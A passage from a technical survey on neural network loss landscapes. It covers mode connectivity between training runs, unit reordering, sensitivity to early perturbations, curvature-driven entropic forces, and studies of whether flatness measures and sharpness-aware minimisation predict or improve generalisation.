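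Averaging the two versions makes all four weights zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Along the line between them, the weights are c and −c in both layers, with c falling from 1 to −1, and the output is $c^2x$. With the training inputs 1 and −1 and the target x, the squared error is $(1-c^2)^2$, which is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle, even though the two networks compute the same function.

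No curved path avoids the ridge in this network, because the first unit's incoming weight has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. At that point the unit is off for every input. The other unit can respond to positive inputs or negative inputs but not both, so the average squared error there is at least 0.5.

Adding a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero removes the obstacle:

1. Set the third unit's incoming weight to −1. Then gradually transfer the outgoing weight of −1 from the second unit to the third. Both compute relu(−x), so the output doesn't change.
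2. The second unit is now idle. Change its incoming weight to 1 and transfer the outgoing weight of 1 from the first unit to the second.
3. The first unit is now idle. Change its incoming weight to −1 and transfer the outgoing weight of −1 from the third unit to the first.

The two original units have swapped positions, and the network computed x throughout. Draxler and colleagues describe a similar swap in a network for XOR.

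Spare units can also connect networks that compute different functions. Suppose that network A uses only the first half of a hidden layer and network B only the second half. Starting from A, give the idle units the incoming weights they have in B. This has no effect, because their outgoing weights are zero. Then shrink A's outgoing weights to zero while B's grow to their full size. The output along the way is

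$$(1-\alpha)f_A+\alpha f_B$$

with α rising from 0 to 1. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of the output, so the loss never rises above the value interpolated between A and B. Finally, give the first half of the layer its weights from B. Trained networks don't leave half their units idle, but Draxler and colleagues point out that one can often shrink them a great deal before the loss rises much, which suggests some slack.

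Nguyen proved in 2019 that the low-loss points of a wide enough network form one connected region. This result is much more general, but it requires a hidden layer with more units than there are training examples, which is far wider than the networks in these experiments.

Where such a theorem applies, it also covers networks that generalise badly. The one that Huang and colleagues deliberately trained to do so would lie in the same connected region as their ordinary network. A low-loss path between two runs is therefore weak evidence that they learned similar things. Even if all runs lay in one low-loss region, that would do little to explain why they generalise.

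### Reruns and new paths

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, question whether the 2018 methods reliably connect independent runs. They found a fault in a training script that Garipov and colleagues released. By default, the script sets the random seed to 1, so two runs start from the same weights. Some randomness remains in how the script crops and flips the images.

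Tian and colleagues ran the script twice with its default seed and once with a different one, then compared the weights layer by layer using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.98 across layers for the two default runs, but never exceeded 0.08 between a default run and the run with the new seed. The default runs were therefore closely related, but not nearly identical. When they applied the bend method to a pair with different seeds, the training loss on the path exceeded 1.15.

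They conclude that the published paths joined only nearby networks, but the fault may not have affected those paths. Garipov and colleagues say they trained from different random weights and ran the path experiments in TensorFlow, whereas the faulty script uses PyTorch, a different library. The failure with different seeds is more worrying because it concerns the method itself, although it comes from a single pair.

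Tian and colleagues also ran Draxler and colleagues' code four times on ResNet-20 with the standard settings. The highest losses on the four paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, whereas Draxler and colleagues had reported an average of 0.03. Part of the gap may arise because the published average covers the best paths among ten networks, including detours through other networks, while each rerun was a single search. But even the best rerun was 16 times as high as the published average. The failed searches don't show that no low-loss path exists, but they make it harder to rely on any one method for finding one.

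Tian and colleagues' method moves from one network to the other in many small steps. Each step shifts some of the weights slightly towards those of the second network, rescales them to their original spread, and trains the network briefly to bring the loss back down. The rescaling is necessary because averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller. Shifting every layer at once works for simple networks but fails for more complex ones, where the layers have to be added group by group.

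On CIFAR-10, they connected at least ten pairs of independent runs for each of three networks, including a small transformer, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 along the paths. With more tuning, they kept it below 0.006 for a pair of ResNet-18 networks. They also connected networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay. One standard path for ResNet-18 took 35,000 moves and 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The test loss rose along that path while the training loss stayed low, as one would expect if the region of low training loss also contains networks that generalise less well.

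Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions. They trained the diffusion model on photographs of flowers. For each network they connected one pair of runs by a path, along which training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and 0.09 for NanoCLIP. Draxler and colleagues' method, applied to the same networks, gave paths that peaked at 0.17 and 6.69.

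Although the loss was low along the diffusion path, pictures from the middle of the path were generally worse than those from its ends by a standard measure of image quality. The path also stopped slightly short of the second network. The loss peaked at 0.038 on the straight line across the remaining gap, compared with 0.034 on the path itself, so the gap probably contains no large barrier.

There is now fairly good evidence that independent runs of small image classifiers end in one connected low-loss region. The evidence for other networks is limited, and Tian and colleagues note that existing theory covers only relatively simple networks under strong assumptions.

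### Reordering the units

Another possible explanation for barriers on the straight line is that the two networks have their units in different orders, as in the two-unit example. A layer of 600 units has 600! possible orders, a number with about 1,400 digits, and nothing makes two runs from different random weights settle on the same one. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that solutions found by SGD will probably have no barrier between them once the units of one network are reordered to match the other. If they are right, the many straight-line basins are largely copies of a single basin with the units in different orders.

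Testing the conjecture requires a way to find the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed several in *Git Re-Basin* (2022). One of them, weight matching, looks for the order that brings the weights of the two networks as close together as possible. If A and B hold the weights into one layer of each network, and P reorders the units of B, the squared distance is

$$\|A-PB\|^2=\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2-2\,\langle A,PB\rangle$$

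Reordering doesn't change the size of B, so the pairing of units that brings the two networks closest is the one with the largest sum of products of matching weights. Efficient methods can find this pairing exactly for a single layer. But reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next, so the algorithm has to revisit each layer in turn and may miss the best overall solution. In the two-unit example, matching reduces the squared distance between the original network and the swapped one from 16 to zero and removes the barrier.

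Another method from Ainsworth and colleagues, activation matching, pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. They removed the barrier between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 when the networks were much wider than usual, but a barrier remained at ordinary widths.

That remaining barrier is hard to interpret, because the two networks may lie in different basins or the algorithm may have missed a better order. For this reason, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), discussed below, treats a barrier after matching as an upper bound. But if the conjecture fails at ordinary widths, its success in very wide networks doesn't explain why ordinary ones end up with similar accuracy.

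Transformers pose a further problem because reordering is only one of their symmetries. In the simplest case, where the two attention matrices described earlier are single numbers, weights of 1 and 1 give the same scores as −1 and −1, but averaging the two pairs of weights gives a score of zero for every input. Reordering units can't correct this, so a fair test of the conjecture for transformers has to allow for the other symmetries too. According to Yao and colleagues, matching by reordering has nevertheless produced nearly barrier-free lines in some newer designs. They cite *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), on networks that send each input to only a few of many parallel parts.

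### Splitting a run

Two runs that start from the same weights don't need their units matched, because the units start in the same order. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues used such runs to find out when a network settles on a basin. They trained a network partway, copied it, finished training each copy with a different order of examples, and measured the barrier between the finished copies.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Copies that split at the start generally ended with a high loss between them, but this loss fell rapidly as the shared period grew. Copies that shared only a small fraction of training were linearly connected. On very simple problems, no shared period may be necessary. Tian and colleagues cite Frankle and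 colleagues as finding that even independent runs of LeNet, a small early image network, often have a low-loss line between them when trained on MNIST digits.

Copies of a network that start from the same weights can end up in different straight-line basins. Early in training, the order of examples affects which basin a copy ends up in, but later it largely stops mattering. Yang and colleagues observed a similar freezing but dated it much later. The dates needn't conflict, because Yang's group judged similarity by errors on test images, and two networks in the same straight-line basin can still make different mistakes.

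### The butterfly effect

In a split-run experiment, the copies see different batches for the rest of training. The barrier between them could come from thousands of small differences or from a single early one that training amplifies. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separated these possibilities by making the rest of training identical. Their procedure was:

1. Train a network for a chosen number of steps.
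2. Copy it and make one small change to the weights of the copy.
3. Finish training both networks with exactly the same batches, in the same order and with the same image distortions.
4. Measure how far apart they end, mainly by the loss barrier on the training data.

They made two kinds of change. One imitated a single extra training step on a random batch. The other added random noise to all the weights, scaled to match the noise used to initialise the network. They varied the size of the change and when in training they made it.

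For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the start of training by only 0.01% of their initial scale led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was also enough to produce one. The two kinds of change had similar effects at the start, so the sensitivity probably comes from the network's early state rather than from a special direction in weight space.

The sensitivity declined quickly. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into 25,000. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier. The most sensitive period fell well inside the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising.

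Ly and Gong had seen similar sensitivity in networks trained on partly corrupted labels. Kwok and colleagues found it with ordinary labels, and they also found barriers along the straight lines in weight space between the trained networks.

Training was more stable with a warm-up ten times as long, batches four times as large, or a shallower but wider network. It was less stable with the Adam optimiser or weight decay. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up helped more than either alone, but a change at the very start of training still produced a barrier.

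Kwok and colleagues looked for the exponential growth that "butterfly effect" usually suggests, but didn't find it in either the barrier or the distance between the weights. A simple linear model of training predicts exponential growth, so it doesn't explain the divergence.

Weight matching did not reduce the barriers either. Kwok and colleagues think it unlikely that the algorithm missed a better ordering of the units, because it usually lowers barriers between networks that started from different weights. They infer that the copies differ in more than the order of their units. The copies' internal representations had also diverged. Matching may have had little to correct, since the copies began with their units in the same order.

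If "basin" means a convex region, these results are evidence against the idea that one basin is so broad that nearly every run ends in it. Changing one weight changes where training ends, even though the amount of flat ground stays the same. The networks reached similar test accuracy across all the settings, 88% to 90%, which fits a landscape with many basins of similar quality. The results don't show whether those basins are broad, or whether their breadth is related to the accuracy.

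### Pre-trained models

Training is far less sensitive to changes when it starts from a pre-trained network. Neyshabur and colleagues had already found no loss barrier between runs started from the same pre-trained image network. Kwok and colleagues measured how stable such a network is by increasing the size of the change until the copies diverged.

When ResNet-50 networks were pre-trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and then trained on the other, the later runs were generally more stable than runs from random weights. Longer pre-training increased their stability, and moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse. Larger and earlier changes again produced larger barriers, as they did in vision transformers.

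Language models behaved less regularly. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training and continued training each on several language tasks. On two of them, the longest pre-training led to the largest barriers. One task was to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the other was to judge whether one text follows from another. They speculate that the model had fitted its pre-training data too closely and become brittle. For OLMo, a larger language model, which they trained further on mathematics problems, longer pre-training could again reduce stability. (Fine-tuned language models in separate basins can also generalise differently, as Juneja and colleagues found.)

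The distance between the final weights predicted the barrier well for image networks trained from random weights, but hardly at all for the fine-tuned language models. Two fine-tuned language models can therefore be far apart in the same straight-line basin or close together in different ones. A common starting point often keeps runs in the same basin, but the strength of this effect depends on the model, the task and the length of pre-training, and nobody has yet established why.

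### Curvature as a barrier

If low-loss paths connect separate runs, one might expect the noise in SGD to carry a network along them. In practice, training tends to settle near one end. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that this is because the valley gets narrower in the middle, even where its floor is level. Their simplest model has one coordinate y along the valley and another, x, across it:

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

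The floor at x = 0 has the same height everywhere, but the curvature g(y) of the walls varies. Noise of strength T keeps pushing the network up the walls, and the average of x² settles at T/g(y). Where the walls get steeper along the valley, a network slightly above the floor can lower its loss by moving back to where the valley is wider. On average, the network moves as if the floor had the height

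$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$$

(Di Carlo and colleagues give twice this value, apparently because they dropped a factor of one half, but the argument is the same.) Physicists call this kind of push an entropic force. It disappears without noise, and in SGD it should be stronger with higher learning rates and smaller batches.

In the long run, the share of time the network spends near y is proportional to $g(y)^{-1/2}$, and so to the width of the valley there. If the curvature is four times as high in one direction, the network spends half as much time there. If it is four times as high in 100 independent directions, the share falls by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The argument from volume multiplies widths in the same way. Training could therefore almost never enter a narrow stretch of a connected valley, even though the loss there is no higher.

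The formula assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, but SGD noise tends to be stronger where the curvature is higher. If the noise's variance across the valley is T times g(y), the average of x² is T and the effective height becomes $\tfrac12Tg(y)$. The effective height then rises in proportion to the curvature instead of its logarithm, so the push towards flat regions would be stronger.

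Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on CIFAR-10. Using Draxler and colleagues' method, they found paths with no loss barrier, which is some reassurance after Tian and colleagues' failed reruns. The loss was often lower in the middle of a path than at its ends. But the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian rose away from the ends, and kept rising where the loss was nearly constant.

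They then placed networks on a path and trained them with a modified SGD that takes 15 ordinary steps and then moves the network back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted towards the nearest end, even where the loss rose slightly along the way. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as would be expected of an entropic force.

The split-run experiments gave a similar result. As the shared training period grew, the bump in loss between the finished copies shrank quickly, but the bump in the largest eigenvalue persisted longer. Two copies can therefore pass the usual test for linear mode connectivity and still have a sharper region between them. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that early in training, loss barriers mainly determine where a run goes, while entropic forces matter more later.

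These experiments don't establish that curvature confines an ordinary run. Without the correction back to the path, SGD moved away from it in other directions, so the drift shows what happens to a network held on one particular path. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that how they chose among the many possible paths between two networks may affect the curvature. They saw similar bumps on straight and curved paths, which makes the choice of path less likely to be the whole explanation.

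Part of the rise could also come from the size of the weights. In networks with batch normalisation, shrinking the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves the function almost unchanged but makes the loss more sharply curved, and halving them multiplies the curvature by four. Averages of unrelated weights are smaller than the originals, so a path that passes near the average may be sharper for this reason alone. This sharpness would still affect training, because SGD responds to the curvature in the coordinates it uses, but it would not mean that the functions in the middle of the path are more fragile than those at the ends.

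Di Carlo and colleagues also propose that entropic barriers keep training away from networks that fit the training data but generalise badly. This would ease the problem posed by connected low-loss regions, since a path to a bad network would matter little if noise kept pushing training back from it. They leave the idea to future work. Testing it would require following low-loss paths from ordinary networks to deliberately bad ones and checking whether the curvature rises along the way and stays high at the bad end.

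## 2019 to 2026: whether flatness predicts or improves generalisation

The flat minima hypothesis makes two predictions, which need different experiments. The first is that among many trained networks, the flatter ones should have lower test error. An experiment testing this can mislead because the settings of a training run affect both flatness and accuracy, so the two can be correlated without one causing the other. The second is that a training method that deliberately makes a network flatter should lower its test error. An experiment testing this can also mislead, because such a method will usually change other things too.

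### Ranking thousands of networks

Keskar and colleagues had compared six networks at two batch sizes. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three options for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, depth, width, and dropout (switching off random units during training). This gave $3^7=2187$ networks. They stopped every run at a training loss of about 0.01, because otherwise the remaining loss would help to predict the test error. Repeats, and further runs on photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

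They then took more than 40 measures and checked whether each ranked the networks in the same order as their generalisation error. Their score was Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0.5 means the measure puts 75% of pairs in the right order.

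A measure can score well by reflecting a single setting. For example, a measure that recorded a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and then averages the results over all seven settings. The depth-recording measure scores 0.11 on this test.

| Measure | Overall correlation | Controlled correlation |
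|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, using random changes | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm (from products of weights along paths through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (from the most each layer can stretch its input) | −0.537 | −0.434 |

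The sharpness measures, which depend on how far the weights can move before the training error exceeds 10%, did best overall. The version that measures this movement relative to each weight's size put about three quarters of pairs of networks in the right order. Many of the networks differed very little in generalisation, so they were hard to rank. Even the true generalisation error, with random noise of two percentage points added, got a controlled score of only 0.487, although its overall score was 0.714.

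However, the training settings alone predicted generalisation nearly as well. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, the best sharpness measure scored 0.762, and ranking the networks by learning rate scored 0.733. For weight decay, the two scores were 0.741 and 0.735. For batch size, they were 0.570 and 0.652, so the setting was the better predictor. Sharpness might therefore mostly reflect the training settings.

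Jiang and colleagues tested how much a measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two of their settings are already known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 3.6% for the spectral bound and 16.4% for the true error with noise of two points added. Sharpness therefore provided a little information beyond any two settings.

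### Averages that hide failures

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to Jiang and colleagues' averaging and proposed judging a measure by its worst case, because a low average error can hide serious failures. For example, a measure that is always right in nine comparisons and always wrong in a tenth has an average error of only 10%, but in the tenth comparison it is less reliable than a coin toss.

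They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers. Each comparison involved two set-ups that differed in one respect: learning rate, depth, width, dataset or amount of training data. They ran each set-up ten times, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison, and recorded how often each of 24 measures ranked a pair's generalisation incorrectly. They dropped comparisons in which the difference in generalisation could not be distinguished from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons for width.

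Across about 1.6 million rankings, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time. Most handled changes in the amount of training data well but had much more difficulty with changes in depth. For example, a PAC-Bayes flatness measure that accounts for the size of the weights did well when networks went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. For changes in learning rate, measures based on the size of the weights did best, which fits poorly with the idea that large learning rates help by leading to flat minima.

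The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did fairly well on average in both. The worst-case standard is severe, because a measure fails it on one bad comparison among thousands. Comparing networks of different depths or widths also means comparing minima in different loss landscapes, which the geometric argument does not cover. But a measure that explains generalisation should at least come with an account of where it stops working, and none of these did. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are still fragile.

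### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Defenders of flatness could still object that these studies used the wrong measures or compared the wrong networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) addressed much of this objection. It used adaptive sharpness, which doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, and compared only networks with the same architecture, measured on the same training images or sentences. It also measured sharpness with and without normalising the network's outputs. Without normalisation, a classifier that already fits its training data can look flatter merely because its outputs are larger.

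They looked for either of two results. The stronger was a high correlation between sharpness and test error. The weaker was that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. They found neither in three collections of models that other researchers had trained:

- In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative, so in some measurements the flattest networks tended to be the worst.
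- The second collection had 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. All but one had received further training on ImageNet. Sharpness didn't identify the best of them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and on sketches and other unusual images the flatter versions did worse.
- The third had 50 copies of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a set of tricky sentences where the copies' error ranged from 45% to 95%.

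The BERT result is the hardest to dismiss because the copies differed only in their random seeds, so differences in training settings could not have masked a real effect of flatness. Juneja and colleagues had found that a copy's straight-line basin did predict its performance on sentences of this kind.

The ImageNet models may have stopped short of a minimum, in which case their sharpness partly measures the slope. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 small transformers on CIFAR-10, kept only those with at most 1% training error, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among residual networks trained with the same image distortions, sharpness and test error correlated strongly. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 with another. Transformers showed no strong positive correlation,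 even among those trained with the same distortions, and the correlation across all of them was −0.68 when outputs were not normalised.

The proposed explanation is that sharpness largely tracks the learning rate. Networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter, and a higher learning rate usually helps a residual network trained from scratch. It can harm CLIP during fine-tuning, because large steps overwrite features that the model learned from a much bigger dataset. The flatter versions then do worse on unusual images. If this is right, the studies of small convolutional networks found a correlation between flatness and generalisation because high learning rates help in that setting.

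Andriushchenko and colleagues also used a very simple model to show that no definition of sharpness can suit all data. It is a linear model whose coefficients β are products of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With a suitable scaling of the changes and simplified inputs, the sharpness at a minimum for random changes is

$$|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|+\dots+|\beta_d|$$

and the sharpness for the worst change is the largest $|\beta_i|$. Take the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first measure gives 1 and 2, so it rates the first list as flatter. The second measure gives 1 and 0.5, so it rates the second list as flatter. If only a few inputs really matter, the first measure is the better guide to generalisation, and if all of them matter a little, the second is. Someone would have to know which kind of data they had before choosing how to measure flatness. Even in 200 models trained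 on data with few relevant inputs, where the first measure is the right one, its correlation with test loss was about 0.8.

These results don't rule out every flatness measure. Relative flatness was not among the twelve definitions, and Petzka and colleagues report that it correlates with generalisation more strongly than earlier measures. But Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the evidence for it as coming from a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the sort of network where other measures work too.

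### The probability of a function

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues at Oxford compared flatness with P(f), the probability that a network with random initial weights gives a particular set of answers, f, on all the training and test inputs before any training. In the counting argument for short descriptions, a function with probability $2^{-k}$ is treated like a k-bit description, so a more probable function has a tighter bound on its error. P(f) is the volume in parameter space of all the settings that compute f, weighted by how likely they are as starting weights, so rescaling a network doesn't change it. Flatness describes only the neighbourhood of one such setting.

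Like Huang and colleagues, they produced networks that fit the training data but generalise badly, in this case by adding wrongly labelled images to the training set. The more they added, the worse the network did on test images. They used 500 MNIST digits in two groups and 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and cats. Sampling can't find functions as improbable as the ones these networks learned, so they estimated P(f) with an approximation based on infinitely wide networks.

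With plain SGD, both P(f) and flatness went with better test accuracy, but the points for flatness were much more scattered. When they trained a small fully connected network with Adam, the link with flatness broke down and the link with P(f) stayed as it was. The same happened with Entropy-SGD, a method designed to seek flat regions. (For a deeper residual network on CIFAR-10, switching to Adam did less damage.)

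Flatness also changed while the function stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to zero training error in 140 epochs, then kept training it for another 1,000. P(f) stayed constant, but the minimum kept getting flatter as the loss fell. At epoch 639 they rescaled the weights by a factor of 5.9. The sharpness jumped, then fell back quickly as training continued. This supports the suspicion that training rarely leaves networks in the badly unbalanced states that Dinh and colleagues constructed.

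This experiment is closer to the original puzzle than the comparisons of training settings, because it compares networks that generalise with networks that fit the same images but don't generalise. Flatness predicted generalisation to some extent, at least with SGD. But computing P(f) requires the network's answers on the test images (though not the correct labels), which ordinary flatness measures don't use. The estimates of P(f) also come from an idealised network, and the networks that generalised badly were deliberately made to do so. Still, changing the optimiser altered flatness a great deal and generalisation hardly at all, which is a problem for the flat minima hypothesis.

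### Training for flatness

Correlations can't show what would happen if one made a network flatter. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, developed a training method that tries to do this, partly because Jiang and colleagues had found sharpness so promising. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

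$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)\Big]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, and the second is ordinary weight decay. Finding the highest loss exactly would be too slow. For a small change δ the loss rises by about $\delta\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$, which is greatest when δ points straight uphill, so SAM approximates the search with a single step. Each update has two parts:

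1. Compute the gradient and go uphill by a distance ρ, to the point $\theta_t+\hat\delta_t$, where $\hat\delta_t=\rho\,\nabla L(\theta_t)/\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|$.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, go back to $\theta_t$, and take an ordinary downhill step with the new gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+\hat\delta_t)$$

The valley $L=\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, with the curvature λ as a second variable, shows why SAM favours flat regions. The gradient with respect to λ is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is so small near the floor, at θ = 0.001, that gradient descent barely reduces λ. With ρ = 0.05, SAM computes the gradient at about θ = 0.051, where the gradient with respect to λ is roughly 2,600 times as large.

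SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. To allow for this in their CIFAR image classification tests, Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training up to twice as many epochs and took its best result. The ImageNet rows below likewise compare 200 epochs of SAM with up to 400 of ordinary training.

| Network and data | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, SAM |
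|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, simple distortions | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100, stronger distortions | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with extra regularisation, CIFAR-100, stronger distortions | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.5% |

SAM improved generalisation in nearly every experiment, including those with large pretrained models fine-tuned on new datasets. The gains were smaller for networks that already had a lot of regularisation. SAM also led to flatter minima. In one WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM.

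SAM's biggest gains came when training labels were wrong. After Foret and colleagues corrupted 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a residual network trained with SGD classified 26.2% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 77.9% when trained with SAM. But Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and doesn't aim at flatness, reached 70.2%. A method can also do well on this test by fitting fewer of the wrong labels, and a gain made that way would be little evidence that flat networks generalise better than sharp ones when both fit all their training data.

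Some details of SAM suggest that it doesn't work purely by minimising its stated objective. The approximation above leaves out terms that involve the Hessian. Including them should bring SAM closer to that objective, but it made the results worse in an initial experiment. The theorem that motivates SAM concerns sharpness on the whole training set. In practice, each processor computes its own uphill step from a small group of examples, and smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy. Sharpness measured on small groups also predicted generalisation better. If the flatness of the full training loss mattered most, larger groups should have worked at least as well.

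Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which SAM was particularly helpful for vision transformers, which otherwise ended at very sharp minima. Yet among the transformers in their own experiments, flatter networks did not reliably generalise better. These results can both hold if SAM improves transformers through something other than the flatness it produces.

### Flat networks that only memorise

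In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found cases simple enough to work out exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. Their experiments used d = 30 and 100 training examples, which leaves about a billion possible inputs outside the training set. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

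When each hidden unit has a bias, one can build a network that does nothing but memorise. Give it one unit for each training example $x_i$, computing

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_i\cdot x-29)$$

up to a constant factor. For $x=x_i$ the product is 30, so the unit's output is 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the product is at most 28 and the output is 0. With suitable outgoing weights, this network gives the right label on every training example and 0 on everything else, so it has learned nothing about the rule.

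It is also as flat as a network that fits the data can be. For squared error, the trace at such a network is twice the average, over the training examples, of the squared gradient of the output. If a single unit responds to an example, with activation h and outgoing weight w, that squared gradient is

$$31\,w^2+h^2$$

where 31 comes from the 30 inputs and the bias. The output must be 1 or −1, so |wh| = 1, and the expression can't be less than $2\sqrt{31}\approx11.1$. Wen and colleagues prove that using more units can't lower it. The memorising network reaches this minimum once the weights are scaled so that $h^2=\sqrt{31}$, and its trace is then about 22.3.

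A network with four units that computes the rule correctly on every input has the same trace as the network that is right only on its training inputs. One of the four units is relu($x_1+x_2-1$), which responds only when the first two numbers are both 1, and the other three cover the remaining combinations. Again exactly one unit responds to each input, so the trace calculation is the same.

Removing the biases changes the answer completely. A unit without a bias responds to at least a quarter of all possible inputs, so it can't single out one example. Wen and colleagues prove that, given enough training data, all the flattest networks of this type generalise. They did the same analysis for simplified versions of two common normalisation steps, and then trained each type of network with SAM:

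| Network | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but that minimum generalised much worse. Test accuracy with SAM began to fall after 4,000 epochs. So making a network flatter can harm generalisation. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function didn't prevent the harm.

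The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the usual explanation that flatness leads to good generalisation. With simplified layer normalisation, which divides the hidden activations by their overall size, some of the flattest networks only memorise, yet SAM found ones that generalise almost perfectly. Flatness can't explain this result, because the flattest networks include both kinds. Something else about how SAM moves through parameter space must have led it to the ones that generalise, but Wen and colleagues don't know what.

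These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and networks trained on photographs may not have memorising solutions that are so flat. In the third row, SAM's largest units depended almost entirely on the two relevant inputs, as supporters of flatness would hope. But the examples refute the general claim that the flattest networks that fit the data must generalise. They also show that SAM's success on real data doesn't prove that flatness is the reason for it.

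### Averaged weights and lopsided valleys

Another way to reach flatter solutions is to average the weights that a single run passes through. According to Foret and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can lead to flatter minima and better generalisation. Points from late in one run, unlike points from independent runs, tend to lie in the same straight-line basin. SGD keeps moving around the bottom of that basin, and the average is closer to the middle than most of the points averaged. Averaging might therefore improve generalisation by cancelling out noise, even if flatness itself had no effect.

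A single number for flatness also cannot describe valleys that are steep on one side and gentle on the other, which researchers began to study as asymmetric valleys in 2019. Suppose that the curvature is 100 to the left of the minimum and 1 to the right, and that the test loss is the training loss shifted by 0.1 in either direction with equal probability. At the training minimum, the test loss is 0.5 for one shift and 0.005 for the other, an average of about 0.25. At a point 0.1 to the right, it is 0 or 0.02, an average of 0.01. It is therefore better to stop on the gentle side, slightly above the minimum. A network bouncing around the valley spends more of its time on that side, so averaging its weights would tend to put it there. This argument assumes that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss, and it shares all the weaknesses of that assumption.

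### Sensitivity in language models

Recent evidence about how sensitive language models are to changes in their weights comes from training them further. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared OLMo-1B at two stages of pre-training, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After both versions were trained to follow instructions, the one with 30% more pre-training did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

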